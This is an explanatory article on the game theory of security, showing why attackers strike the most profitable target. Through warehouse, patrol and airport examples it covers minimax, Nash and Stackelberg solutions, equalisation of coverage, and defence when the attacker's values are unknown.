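# Game theory of red-teaming and adversarial probing: why attackers concentrate on the weakest vulnerability they can see

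## An opponent who looks before choosing where to attack

The game theory of attack and defence treats the protection of several things at once as a game between two players. The defender allocates protection, such as guards, locks or inspections, and the attacker chooses where or how to strike, often after looking. Its central result is that the attacker strikes wherever they gain most, so overall security depends on the worst point rather than the average. Mathematicians and economists developed the basic theory in the twentieth century, and later researchers applied it to airports, power grids, payment cards and computer networks.

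### Chance hazards and opponents who choose

Raising a town's flood wall by a metre doesn't change how often the river rises. Engineers can therefore use past floods to estimate how often the river will rise above a given height, and work out what the extra metre is worth. But a burglar who finds new bars on the window tries the back door. Past burglaries were responses to the old defences, so they are a poor guide to what burglars will do against new ones.

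In computer security, Schneier (2001) drew this contrast in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, distinguishing "Murphy's computer", which has to work despite random errors, from "Satan's computer", which has to work while an intelligent opponent tries to make it fail at the worst possible moment. The second name comes from Anderson and Roger Needham.

The standard methods of risk analysis were developed for accidents and natural hazards such as hurricanes, which do not adapt to defences. Bier, Cox and Azaiez (2009), in *Game Theoretic Risk Analysis of Security Threats*, point out that an analyst who adds a safeguard to such a model without changing the threat will usually overestimate what the safeguard achieves. If the United States had put anthrax sterilisers in every post office and the public had known, an attacker might have sent the anthrax by private courier instead.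 An opponent can also change how hard he tries. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, modelled an attacker who sets his level of effort after seeing the defence. More protection sometimes led him to try harder, to make up for the lower chance of damage, and sometimes to ease off, because the attack had become less rewarding.

### A guard, a thief and two doors

Suppose a warehouse has two doors, with goods worth £600 behind the front door and £300 behind the back. Each night, one guard can watch one door and a thief can try one door. The thief gets nothing if the guard is there and takes the goods if not. A player's *payoff* is what that player gains or loses from an outcome. Every pound the thief gains is a pound the owner loses, so this is a *zero-sum game*.

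A *best response* is the action that gives a player the most, given what the other player does. If the guard always watches the front, the thief's best response is the back door, for £300. If the guard always watches the back, it is the front door, for £600. The guard can do better than either by using a *mixed strategy*, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Let him roll a die each evening and watch the front on a one, two, three or four. The front door is then open to the thief one night in three, so trying it brings him £200 on average, and the back door is open two nights in three, which also brings £200. If the guard watched the front any more often, the back door would pay more than £200, and if he watched it any less, the front door would. Choosing the defence that makes the attacker's best available payoff as small as possible is called *minimax*, and in this warehouse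 the minimax defence is the die. (The two doors end up paying the thief the same, a common mark of a good defence.)

The table gives the owner's average nightly loss for four habits of the guard. In the "fire" column, a fire replaces the thief. It is equally likely to start at either door, and it destroys the goods there unless the guard is present to put it out.

| The guard's habit | Fire at a random door | Thief who knows the habit | Thief who sees the guard tonight |
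|---|---|---|---|
| Always the front | £150 | £300 | £300 |
| Front half the time | £225 | £300 | £450 |
| Front two nights in three | £200 | £200 | £400 |
| Always the back | £300 | £600 | £600 |

The guard should stand at the front with the most valuable goods every night if the danger is fire, but he should divide his time if it is a thief who knows his habits. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) found that a defender splitting a limited budget among many sites should likewise concentrate the money on priority sites when the threat is chance, but spread it out when the threat is an adversary.

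The last two columns differ because a thief can know the guard's probabilities without knowing where the guard is tonight. A thief who has watched the building for a year may know that the guard favours the front two nights in three, but he still has to gamble. If he can look through the window before choosing, he goes to the other door every time and averages £400 against a guard who rolls the die. The guard would then do better to stay at the front and accept a loss of £300. The owner therefore has to hide each night's roll from the thief, even though the thief can safely know the odds.

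If the thief doesn't know the guard's habit, each chooses without knowing what the other will do, and the thief has to be unpredictable too. If he went to the front every night, the guard would be waiting for him. The strategies are stable when the guard watches the front two nights in three and the thief tries the front one night in three. Each strategy is then a best response to the other, which is the definition of a *Nash equilibrium*. The thief goes more often to the door with less behind it because the guard is there less often.

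In a *Stackelberg game*, the defender commits to a strategy and the attacker responds after observing it. The defender can commit to a mixed strategy, in which case the attacker sees the odds but not the outcome. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, recall a standard theorem that minimax, Nash and Stackelberg all give the same answer in finite two-player zero-sum games. The warehouse owner therefore loses £200 a night whether or not the thief has studied the guard.

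### Why averages mislead

Many official rankings of targets use the formula Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence, where threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability the probability that it succeeds, and consequence the damage if it does. The US Department of Homeland Security used a method based on this formula for chemical plants, which lets the analyst add up the risks of separate assets. Bier, Cox and Azaiez object that the three factors are not independent. An intelligent attacker prefers targets that are both vulnerable and valuable, so multiplying the averages can badly understate the danger. If the guard always watches the back door, the averages over the two doors are one half for threat, one half for vulnerability and £450 for consequence. The formula then gives a risk of £112.50 a door, or £225 for the building, but a thief who knows the guard's habit uses the front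 door and takes £600.

A deeper difficulty with the first factor is that the attacker may read the estimate. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, contrast this with an earthquake, whose location doesn't depend on anyone's risk assessment. They imagine experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two because they are unlikely to work. He picks the middle one, so the ranking is wrong because he read it. Another attacker, unsure of his own judgement, tries whatever the experts think most likely to succeed. The ranking is then right only because he followed it, and a list drawn up at random would have predicted his choice just as well.

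Keeping the assessment secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker can do his own research. In a worked example from the same paper, attack plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against no defence. The defender can cut the toll of one plan to 100,000, or the toll of each to 200,000. The attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. Six times in ten he learns that it would, and uses it. Otherwise he turns to A, which succeeds three times in ten. Splitting the defence saves 576,000 lives on average, compared with 540,000 for defending against B alone. Conventional reasoning would put everything into stopping B, on the assumption that the attacker will choose it, and that would be right if his research could not change his mind. The figures are invented and the gap is modest, but the example shows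 that the probability of an attack depends on what the attacker will know when he chooses. The defender's experts may not know that, however well calibrated they are.

### The weakest point

In ordinary speech the weakest point of a defence is the place with the least protection. The theory needs a different definition: the weakest point is the target or method with the highest expected payoff to the attacker after costs. If the defender covers a target with probability *c*, the attacker gains *V* when it is uncovered and nothing when it is covered, and an attempt costs him *k* either way, then his net payoff there is

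(1 − *c*) × *V* − *k*

and the weakest point is the target for which this number is largest.

The two meanings can easily point to different places. Suppose the guard watches the front door 60% of the time and the back door 40%. The back door has less protection, but it pays the thief only £180 on average against £240 at the front, so the front door is the weakest point. Now suppose the front door faces a lit street and an attempt there costs the thief £100 in preparation. His net payoff at the front falls to £140, and the weakest point moves to the back door although the guard has changed nothing. An unlocked shed with £50 of garden tools in it would be the least protected place on the site, but the thief would ignore it because either door pays more.

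*The Iterated Weakest Link* (Böhme and Moore, 2010) uses a close relative of this definition in a model of computer security, where the weakest link is the threat that costs the attacker least to carry out. The attacker strikes only when it is profitable, so a defender who wants no attacks at all only needs to bring the attacker's net payoff from the most profitable target below zero. The attacker is certain what each attack would cost him, but the defender can only estimate it and may be quite wrong about which of his points is the weakest.

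Costs like the thief's £100 mean that the game is no longer zero-sum, because he spends money that the owner does not receive. Propaganda value can have a similar effect, when a target matters more to a terrorist group than its loss would matter to the defender. In such games, moving first and being watched can be an advantage. If the thief and guard choose blind, then at the Nash equilibrium the guard watches the front five nights in nine, the thief tries the front one night in three, and the owner loses an average of £200 a night. If the guard instead announces that he watches the front 56% of the time, the front door nets the thief £164 and the back door £168. He therefore goes to the back every night, and the owner's average loss drops to £168. Korzhyk and colleagues note the general rule that a defender who can commit does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium, as long as an attacker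 who is indifferent between two targets picks the one the defender would prefer. A small change in the defence, like the step from five ninths to 56%, is generally enough to break the tie.

This analysis assumes that the guard knows what the thief values and what he would spend, and that the thief calculates correctly. Bier, Cox and Azaiez, who favour such models, concede that many of them credit the players with unrealistic powers of reasoning, and that the theory has had limited predictive power in experiments on standard games such as bargaining. Players who meet repeatedly may come closer to the predicted behaviour through trial and error, but this is little help with an attack that takes long planning and can be tried only once. Bier, Cox and Azaiez still assume that the attacker will exploit whatever weakness the defender leaves, and they recommend simpler models built around that assumption.

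### Probing and red teams

So far the thief has either known the guard's odds or known nothing. Most attackers are somewhere in between, and they learn by *probing*, or testing a defence to find out where it fails. The thief tries the door handles on a few quiet nights and notes when somebody shouts. An owner who wants to learn the same thing sooner can employ a *red team*, people or programs that attack a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, urged the Department of Homeland Security to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries and thought red teams could help. A red team that really tries to win for the adversary helps show how the defender would respond to each course of action.

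### Origins

The earliest forerunner of these models is an allocation game that the French mathematician Émile Borel proposed in 1921. Two officers divide their troops among several battlefields without seeing each other's division, and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it. The game is now called Colonel Blotto, the name Oliver Gross and Robert Wagner gave one of the players in 1950. In a small version, each player splits six troops among three battlefields, listing the numbers from smallest to largest. An even split of 2, 2, 2 beats 1, 1, 4 and draws with 1, 2, 3, so it never loses. With thirteen troops, any fixed split can lose, and the best strategy is to pick at random among three splits. The idea of a leader and a follower came from economics, where Heinrich von Stackelberg described in 1934 a firm that sets its output before its rivals do.

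The phrase "weakest link" came into the theory from the study of public goods, benefits that a whole community shares. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule the community gets only the smallest contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain, and under the best-shot rule it gets only the largest. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the rules to computer systems, using a city wall as an illustration. The wall's strength may depend on the builders' combined effort, or on its height at the lowest point, or there may be several walls of which only the highest matters. When the lowest point determines strength, reliability depends on the contributor with the least to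 gain from effort relative to its cost, and falls as more contributors join.

Neither rule requires an attacker, since water also comes over a dike at its lowest stretch. In these papers, the minimum is the least effort made by any one of several people on the same side. An attacker appears only in Varian's closing notes, which compare the two sides' ratios of cost to benefit. If the defender's ratio is lower, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter him. If it is higher, the defender has to make as much effort as he can. Later work on security focused on the attacker's choice and treated the weakest link as the point he would attack.

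The theory's best-known uses are in airport and airline security. Los Angeles International Airport adopted a program called ARMOR to schedule bomb-sniffing dog patrols and police checkpoints on the roads to its terminals. The US Federal Air Marshals Service used a related program, IRIS, to assign armed marshals to flights. Both programs compute a randomised schedule on the assumption that attackers will study it and choose their best response. That assumption is doubtful for air marshals, who may be under cover. Korzhyk and colleagues proved that the best strategy to commit to is also a Nash equilibrium strategy if the attacker can strike only one target and any guard or marshal who can cover a set of targets can also be assigned to any part of that set. Under those conditions, the defender can use the same schedule without knowing whether anyone is watching. The Los Angeles checkpoints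 meet the condition on coverage because each covers a single target, but air marshals may not, because they fly out on one plane and back on another.

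## Why the attacker picks one point and the defender evens out the risk

The warehouse guard had two doors to watch and only had to choose what share of nights to spend at the front. Most defenders have more places to protect, so they have more ways to divide their protection badly. The best division follows from how the attacker chooses between targets.

Write *vᵢ* for what the attacker gains from target *i* if nothing protects it, and *cᵢ* for its *coverage*, the probability that protection is there when he strikes. With his costs left aside for the moment, the formula for his average payoff shortens to

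*vᵢ*(1 − *cᵢ*)

### Why the attacker concentrates

Suppose the attacker chooses at random and strikes target *i* with probability *aᵢ*. His expected payoff is the sum of *aᵢvᵢ*(1 − *cᵢ*) over all the targets. This sum is linear in his probabilities, so moving one percentage point of probability from one target to another always changes it by the same amount. If a port has a higher payoff than a station, he gains by moving probability from the station to the port until the station has none left. His expected payoff is also a weighted average of the targets' payoffs, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Putting all the probability on a target with the highest payoff is therefore always a best response. He can do equally well by mixing only if several targets tie for the highest payoff and he mixes only among those.

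This is true whatever the defence, so an analyst looking for the best defence can assume the attacker will strike one target for certain. Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009) make this assumption in *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games*, and call the targets that tie for the attacker's highest expected payoff the *attack set*. The argument covers only a single attack, and the case where an attacker can strike several targets at once needs a separate analysis.

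If the attacker's gain is the defender's loss, the defender loses whatever the attacker gains from the best target, so the defender wants to minimise the largest of the *vᵢ*(1 − *cᵢ*). Extra coverage reduces this loss only at the best target, and only until another target becomes equally good. A defender who keeps adding coverage to whichever target is best for the attacker therefore ends up spreading protection over several.

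Linearity is also why a defender should concentrate resources against a chance hazard, whose fixed probabilities make the expected loss linear in the coverage. Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum (2012), in *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting*, proved that with a fixed threat and one kind of resource, some optimal plan leaves at most one site partly protected and gives every other site full protection or none. Against an attacker, by contrast, every protected site ends up with the same expected loss.

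### Equalisation step by step

Suppose an authority has one patrol to protect a port, a station and a museum. A successful attack does £10 million of damage at the port, £6 million at the station and £3 million at the museum, and the attacker counts the damage as his gain. The patrol can divide its time among the three sites in any proportion, and it stops any attack wherever it is at the time.

Without a patrol, the attacker would choose the port. The patrol's first hours should therefore all go to the port, since time spent anywhere else would still let him gain £10 million there. Once the patrol spends 40% of its time at the port, attacking it would gain him £6 million on average, the same as attacking the station. Adding more time only at the port would then be useless, because he would switch to the station.

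The remaining 60% of the patrol's time has to be split so that the payoffs at the port and the station fall together. Each extra percentage point lowers the port's payoff by £100,000 but the station's by only £60,000, so the station needs five points for every three at the port. The port therefore gets another 22.5 points and the station gets 37.5, which puts the patrol at the port 62.5% of the time and at the station 37.5%. The attacker's payoff is then £3.75 million at either place. He would get only £3 million from the museum even if it were unprotected, so he has no reason to go there and the patrol doesn't need to guard it.

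This procedure is called *equalisation*. Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, analysed it as the baseline case of a wider framework, the case in which protecting one site has no effect on any other. The *Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?* (2008), which accompanies a paper by Shapiro and Siegel on releasing information about vulnerabilities, restates his analysis step by step. In its version, which doesn't require a patrol, an attack on each site has some probability of success, and spending money there lowers that probability. The government spends on the worst site until it ties with the next, then on both until they tie with a third, and so on until the money runs out. How many sites end up level depends on the budget, the possible losses and how quickly spending makes each site safer.

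For the simpler case of coverage, the answer has a formula. If the targets that receive protection all pay the attacker the same amount *P*, then each has coverage 1 − *P*/*vᵢ*. Adding these up for *k* protected targets and a total coverage of *C* gives

*P* = (*k* − *C*) / (1/*v₁* + 1/*v₂* + … + 1/*vₖ*)

With one patrol and two protected targets, *P* is 1 divided by (1/10 + 1/6), or 3.75. The number of protected targets is right if *P* is no higher than the value of any protected target and no lower than the value of any unprotected target. The table gives the result for other amounts of patrol time. For example, 0.4 patrols means one patrol on duty 40% of the time.

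| Patrols | Port | Station | Museum | Attacker's best payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | £10 million |
| 0.4 | 40% | 0% | 0% | £6 million |
| 1 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | £3.75 million |
| 1.2 | 70% | 50% | 0% | £3 million |
| 2 | 83.3% | 72.2% | 44.4% | £1.67 million |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% | £0 |

The museum gets no protection until the authority has more than 1.2 patrols. Extra patrols also reduce the attacker's best payoff by less as more sites need protection. While only the port needs it, an extra tenth of a patrol lowers that payoff by £1 million. The reduction falls to £375,000 once the station needs protection too, and to about £167,000 once the museum does.

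The same calculation can include the attacker's costs if it uses his net payoff instead of his gross payoff. If an attempt on the port costs him £1 million and attempts elsewhere cost him nothing, the patrol can cut its time at the port to 56.25% and spend the rest at the station. Attacking either place then gives him a net payoff of £3.375 million. If an attempt costs him £1 million at every place, 2.4 patrols are enough to leave him with nothing to gain from attacking.

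No place in the table ever loses coverage as the number of patrols grows. The 2012 paper by Golany and colleagues proves that this holds for any number of sites as long as there is one kind of resource, so an authority that receives its budget in instalments never has to move what it has already placed. With two kinds of resource, it may have to. In the paper's example, one site faces a loss of 2 and another a loss of 1. The two resources can be thought of as guards and cameras. A guard reduces the loss by 1 at the larger site or 0.6 at the smaller, and a camera reduces it by 0.8 or 0.2. An authority with one guard should put him at the larger site, which leaves both sites at 1. If two cameras then arrive and the guard stays where he is, the best division of the cameras' time brings both sites down to 0.68. If he moves to the smaller site and both cameras go to the larger, both sites fall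 to 0.4. Moving him helps because he is only slightly better than a camera at the larger site but three times as good at the smaller one.

### Other ways of dividing one patrol

Three other rules are easy to justify to others. The authority could divide the patrol's time equally among the places, divide it in proportion to each place's value, or spend all of it at the most valuable place.

| Rule | Port | Station | Museum | Where the attacker goes | His payoff |
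|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equalisation | 62.5% | 37.5% | 0% | Port or station | £3.75 million |
| In proportion to value | 52.6% | 31.6% | 15.8% | Port | £4.74 million |
| Everything at the port | 100% | 0% | 0% | Station | £6 million |
| Equal shares | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | Port | £6.67 million |

Dividing the patrol's time equally gives the worst result. Equalisation evens out what the attacker can expect to gain, which usually requires very uneven protection. Dividing the time in proportion to value is the best of the three alternatives, but the authority still loses about a quarter more than it needs to. The patrol spends nearly a sixth of its time at a museum that the attacker would have ignored anyway, and too little at the port.

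The numbers are invented, and others would give a different gap. If all the targets were worth the same, equal shares, proportional shares and equalisation would give the same allocation. But real agencies can make this error. In a companion paper, *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006), Powell examined how the US Department of Homeland Security allocated money according to risk. The department recognised that terrorists respond to defences, but Powell argued that its method failed to treat them as fully strategic and that this could misdirect a significant share of the money.

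### Large problems and rosters

A problem with three targets and one patrol can be solved by hand, but real problems can have thousands of targets and hundreds of guards. The obvious method is to list every possible assignment of guards to targets and calculate how often to use each. This was manageable at Los Angeles airport, which had about 800 ways to assign its dog teams to terminals, but with 100 targets and ten guards there are about 17 trillion possible assignments.

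Kiekintveld and colleagues avoided the list by noticing that the result of an attack depends only on which target the attacker chose and whether anyone was protecting it. One coverage number per target is therefore enough, so a problem with 100 targets needs 100 numbers. Their algorithm ORIGAMI finds those numbers by building up the attack set, much as the patrol did. It adds targets in order of how much the attacker would gain from each one if it were unprotected, and works out how much coverage would make all the targets in each larger set equally attractive to the attacker. The defender can leave everything outside the final attack set unprotected. Doubling the number of targets roughly quadruples the computation at most, while the list grows into the trillions.

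Their model also allows for an attacker who loses something when he is caught. If an unprotected target pays him *U* and a protected one pays him *L*, the coverage that holds his expected payoff down to *P* is

(*U* − *P*) / (*U* − *L*)

In one example, the attacker gains 30 at an unprotected target and loses 10 at a protected one. The defender can limit his expected gain to 10 by protecting the target with probability one half. If the attacker lost nothing at a protected target, that probability would have to be two thirds.

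The defender has to turn the coverage numbers into a duty roster. With two patrols, the port needs coverage of 83.3%, the station 72.2% and the museum 44.4%. Over eighteen days, the patrols can spend ten days at the port and the station, five at the port and the museum, and three at the station and the museum. The port then has a patrol on fifteen days, the station on thirteen and the museum on eight, which matches the required coverage. The authority has to choose the pair at random each day, as the warehouse guard did with his die. A roster like this always exists when every guard can go to any single target. Air marshals have to cover an outward and a return flight together, so some sets of coverage numbers that seem achievable with the available marshals can't be turned into a roster.

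### What a strict preference reveals

The equalised patrol leaves the attacker indifferent between the port and the station, which is a sign that the authority has divided its protection well. If he strictly prefers one target, the authority can usually make him worse off by moving some protection there from somewhere else.

Under the proportional rule, the attacker prefers the port, at £4.74 million, to the station, at £4.11 million. If the authority moves the museum's share of the patrol to the port, the port falls to £3.16 million and the museum rises to £3 million. The museum is still too low to attract him, so the station, still at £4.11 million, becomes his first choice. If the authority then moves about six percentage points of the patrol from the port to the station, both come to £3.75 million. He is then indifferent between them, and the authority cannot improve the allocation further.

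In a few situations, the attacker still strictly prefers one target even against the best possible defence. The authority may have too few resources. If it has only a fifth of a patrol and puts all of it at the port, the port is still worth £8 million to the attacker, against £6 million for the alternative, and the authority has no patrols elsewhere to move to the port. Or a target may remain attractive even with full protection. In one example from Korzhyk and colleagues, the attacker gains 2 from a protected target and at most 1 from the alternative.

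Protection may also be hard to move. Nobody can move a flood wall from the port to the station, even if an analyst finds a better way to divide the protection. Moving defenses has drawbacks even in computing, where it looks easy. *Spatial-Temporal Moving Target Defense* (Li, Shen and Zheng, 2020) models a defender who keeps changing a system's configuration, such as its network addresses or operating system, so that the attacker can't settle on a weakness. Every change carries a penalty that depends on both the old configuration and the new one, so the defender has to weigh the benefit of each change against its penalty.

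A record of attacks doesn't by itself show that the attacker prefers one target. An attacker who knows how often the patrol covers each target and hits the port every time may be indifferent between the port and the station, since either is a best response. To find out whether the protection is in the wrong place, the authority has to compare what he could expect to gain at each target.

### Why the station suffers more attacks

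Counting becomes even less reliable when the attacker can't see how the patrol divides its time, because he then has to be unpredictable too. At the Nash equilibrium, the patrol still divides its time in the proportions that even out the risk, and he attacks the port with probability 0.375 and the station with probability 0.625. He therefore attacks the £6 million station more often than the £10 million port.

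The attacker is willing to go to the station because the patrol is there less often. The port and the station both pay him £3.75 million, so any mixture of the two would suit him equally well. But his mixture must also leave the authority with no reason to change its own behaviour, and this determines how often he attacks each one. Extra patrol time at the port saves £10 million multiplied by the probability of an attack there, and at the station it saves £6 million multiplied by the probability there. If the port's figure were higher, the authority would send the patrol to the port more often, and he would no longer be willing to attack it. The figures are equal when he attacks the port 37.5% of the time, since 0.375 × 10 and 0.625 × 6 are both 3.75.

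Korzhyk and colleagues derive a general rule for how the attacker randomizes when each guard can protect any one target. Except in borderline cases, he strikes each target he might attack with a probability inversely proportional to how much protecting it would save the defender. If guarding a target makes a big difference, the attacker has to strike it rarely, because otherwise the defender would always guard it.

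Each side's probabilities depend on the other side's payoffs, because they have to keep the other side indifferent. The patrol's proportions depend on what the attacker gains, and his depend on what the authority saves. The same dependence appears when the authority solves its problem as a *linear program*, an optimisation with a linear goal and linear constraints. The program finds the smallest payoff *P* such that no target pays the attacker more than *P* and the coverage stays within budget. Every linear program has a companion, called its dual, which assigns a value to each constraint. In the 2012 paper by Golany and colleagues, the values for the targets are the attack probabilities. The museum's value is zero because its constraint doesn't limit the solution, and the attacker never goes there. The value for the patrol budget is £3.75 million, the rate at which a little more patrol time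 would reduce the loss.

In this equilibrium, the patrol needs to spend more time at the port even though five in eight attempts take place at the station. The station is attacked more often because the port is better protected. Statistics on past attacks could easily mislead a planner into swapping the patrol's time between the two sites, since the station accounts for about £2.34 million of the average loss of £3.75 million per attempt. But if the patrol spent 62.5% of its time at the station and 37.5% at the port, the attacker would gain an average of £6.25 million per attempt on the port, and once he discovered this he would attack only there.

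### Whether the attacker can see the defence

In the patrol example, the authority should use the same proportions whether or not the attacker knows them. This follows from the theorem on zero-sum games. Most real conflicts aren't exactly zero-sum, so it isn't obvious how widely the result applies.

When the attacker does see the defender's probabilities, the usual solution is a *strong Stackelberg equilibrium*, which is the best commitment the defender can make, assuming the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour.

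The last condition, that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favor, makes no difference in a zero-sum game, because the defender loses the same amount at every tied target. *Mathematical Appendix for Is This Paper Dangerous?* has the attacker pick among them at random. When the two sides value outcomes differently, the condition is there mainly to ensure that the defender has a best strategy. At the warehouse with a lit street, the thief went to the back once the guard watched the front more than five nights in nine. The owner wants the guard at the front for a share of nights above five ninths, but as close to it as possible. There is no smallest number above five ninths, so if the thief broke ties against the owner, the owner could improve on any such share by choosing a slightly smaller one. If the thief breaks ties in the owner's favor, the owner can choose exactly five ninths.

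When the attacker can't see the defence, the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium. Korzhyk and colleagues compared this with the solution for an attacker who can see it. They studied *security games*, where the defender covers targets, the attacker strikes one, and covering the target that is struck always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. They showed that the defender's Nash strategies in these games are the same as the minimax strategies, even if the game isn't zero-sum. The proof replaces the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's, which makes the game zero-sum. This changes the attacker's probabilities but not the defender's equilibrium strategies. A defender facing an attacker who can't see the defence therefore needs to know only what the targets are worth to the attacker.

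Games can have several Nash equilibria, and choosing between them is often a problem. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if one keeps to his left and the other to his right. This kind of mismatch can't happen in a security game, because any equilibrium strategy for the defender forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the attacker. Such equilibria are called *interchangeable*. The attacker's payoff is also the same in all of them, although the defender's can vary. In one example, the defender gets 1 in an equilibrium where the attacker always strikes a certain target, and two thirds in another where he strikes it only two times in three.

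If a guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover just part of it, the defender's strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy. The Los Angeles checkpoints meet this condition. Their teams are also interchangeable, and each can cover any single target, so there is normally only one best set of coverage levels, whether or not the attacker is watching.

An artificial example from Korzhyk and colleagues shows what can go wrong without the condition on groups. It amounts to a town with a bank, a decoy building where the defender is glad to be attacked, and two minor sites. The defender has one team, which must guard either the bank and the decoy together or the two minor sites together. The attacker gets 5 from the decoy if it is unguarded and 2 if it is guarded, 4 from the bank if it is unguarded and 3 if it is guarded, and never more than 1 from a minor site. Guarding both the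 bank and the decoy therefore makes the decoy less attractive relative to the bank. An attacker who is watching will prefer the bank if the team spends more than half its time there and at the decoy. The defender's best plan is to keep the team at the minor sites half the time, even though nobody will ever attack them, so that the attacker still chooses the decoy. The defender then scores 9.5.

If the attacker can't see the team, its absences can't influence him, so any time it spends at the minor sites is wasted. The only Nash strategy is to guard the bank and the decoy all the time. The attacker still attacks the bank, and the defender scores −2. If the team could guard the bank without the decoy, the two solutions would agree again. Air marshals have the same problem with their return flights. In principle a marshal could travel one leg as an ordinary passenger, but he would have to commit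 to doing nothing during a hijacking, and the hijackers would have to believe him.

Examples like this seem to be uncommon. Korzhyk and colleagues generated 1,000 random ten-target games for each of many combinations of settings. When the attacker could strike once and each guard had to cover two or three targets together, generally fewer than 6% of games had a Stackelberg strategy that was not also a Nash strategy. The figure dropped to zero as the guards were given more groups to choose from. Korzhyk and colleagues found this encouraging for air marshals, who mostly cover two flights at a time and have many pairs to choose from. But random payoffs may not resemble those of real flights, and the strategies differed far more often when the attacker could strike several targets at once.

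A defender may not know whether anyone is watching, so the same paper adds a probability that the attacker sees the defender's strategy before he acts. If the probability is one, the result is the Stackelberg game, and if it is zero, neither side sees the other's strategy before choosing. A strategy that solves both of those games is also an equilibrium strategy for every probability in between, because the defender can't gain by changing it whether or not the attacker sees it. When no strategy solves both games, the defender's best strategy may be neither the Stackelberg strategy nor a Nash one, and Korzhyk and colleagues left finding a fast way to calculate it to later work.

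An attacker who can see the defence needs to know only the coverage and his own payoffs, but one who can't see it has to work out his equilibrium probabilities from the defender's payoffs, which he is unlikely to know. Korzhyk and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why the programs in use assume that the attacker watches the defence. Li and colleagues make the same assumption for computer systems because a patient attacker who can probe a system without being noticed will eventually learn the defender's strategy. They therefore treat that strategy as if the defender had announced it at the start.

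## How the result changes with unknown aims, several attacks and layered defences

The equalised patrol depends on several assumptions. The authority knows what each site is worth to the attacker and controls the protection of all of them. The attacker strikes once, faces a single barrier at each site and never miscalculates. These assumptions rarely all hold in practice, and relaxing each one changes the best defence in a different way.

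### Unknown aims

An attacker may want a target for reasons that have little to do with the damage an attack would do. The Statue of Liberty could appeal to a foreign terrorist group because the group's supporters would recognise it. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005; Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) models a defender of two assets who doesn't know how much the attacker values each one.

If an attack on asset *i* succeeds, the attacker gains *aᵢ* and the defender loses *dᵢ*. If it fails, neither gains or loses anything. The defender's spending determines *pᵢ*, the probability that an attack on asset *i* succeeds. The attacker sees these probabilities, knows his own values, and attacks the asset with the larger expected gain, *aᵢpᵢ*. The defender knows only a probability distribution over his values, so she can work out how likely he is to attack each asset but not which one he will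 choose. When she lowers *p₁*, an attack on asset 2 becomes more likely.

This can make an asset too secure. Suppose an airport has two terminals, and a successful attack on either costs £10 million. Attacks on the south terminal succeed 80% of the time, and the airport authority can't lower that rate. It believes the attacker's values for the two terminals are independent, and that each is equally likely to be anything from zero to the same maximum. If attacks on the north terminal succeed with probability *p*, where *p* is at most 80%, the attacker chooses the north with probability *p*/1.6.

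| Success rate at the north terminal | Chance he chooses the north | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | £8.00 million |
| 40% | 25% | £7.00 million |
| 20% | 12.5% | £7.25 million |
| 10% | 6.25% | £7.56 million |

The authority should stop at 40%, even if further protection is free. The attacker has only one attack, and the authority wants him to use it on the north terminal, where he will probably fail. If the north becomes much safer than the south, he will rarely attack it. Extra protection can therefore raise the authority's loss, which never happens in a zero-sum game with known values. Bier found that when the attacker's values are uncertain, any asset, however important, can be overprotected relative to the others.

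It can also be best to leave an asset unprotected, even if that makes it the more likely target. In the earlier example, the port is worth £10 million to the authority and the museum £3 million. Suppose the authority has half a patrol and the same vague beliefs about the attacker. If the patrol spends all its time at the port, attacks there succeed half the time and attacks on the museum always succeed. The attacker chooses the museum three times in four, but the average loss is only £3.5 million, compared with £4.88 million if the patrol is divided equally. Bier remarks that occasional small attacks may be a sign that a defence is working.

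Governments find this hard. Congress guaranteed every US state 0.75% of certain terrorism preparedness grants, which meant dividing 40% of the money equally, regardless of risk. An official from a rural county in Washington State complained that the county had received equipment it would never use but that Seattle needed. In Bier's model, such spending can be harmful as well as wasteful, because it may push an attacker towards a more valuable target.

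Whether protection is worthwhile also depends on the number of targets. If a thousand buildings look alike to the defender, each has one chance in a thousand of being the target. With £10 million at stake, the average loss per building is £10,000, so a £50,000 barrier at each one isn't worth buying. Once there are enough similar targets, a single defender does best to protect none of them, unless she has reason to think the attacker is interested in only a few. Intelligence about his aims is therefore valuable.

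The defender may also be able to deter the attacker from attacking. Bier adds an amount *K* that the attacker gives up by attacking, such as foreign aid or the chance to attack somebody else, so he attacks only if *aᵢpᵢ* exceeds *K*. When *K* is small, raising it makes protection more useful, because a modest improvement in protection may now be enough to deter him. Raising *K* when it is already large makes protection less useful, because an attack is already unlikely, just as countries spend little on defending themselves against their allies.

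### Minimax and maximin

Bier's defender averages over what the attacker might want. A more cautious defender could ignore the attacker's aims and choose the defence that makes her own worst payoff as large as possible, a rule called *maximin*. In a zero-sum game this gives the same answer as minimax, because the attacker's best outcome is the defender's worst. In other games the two rules can lead to different choices.

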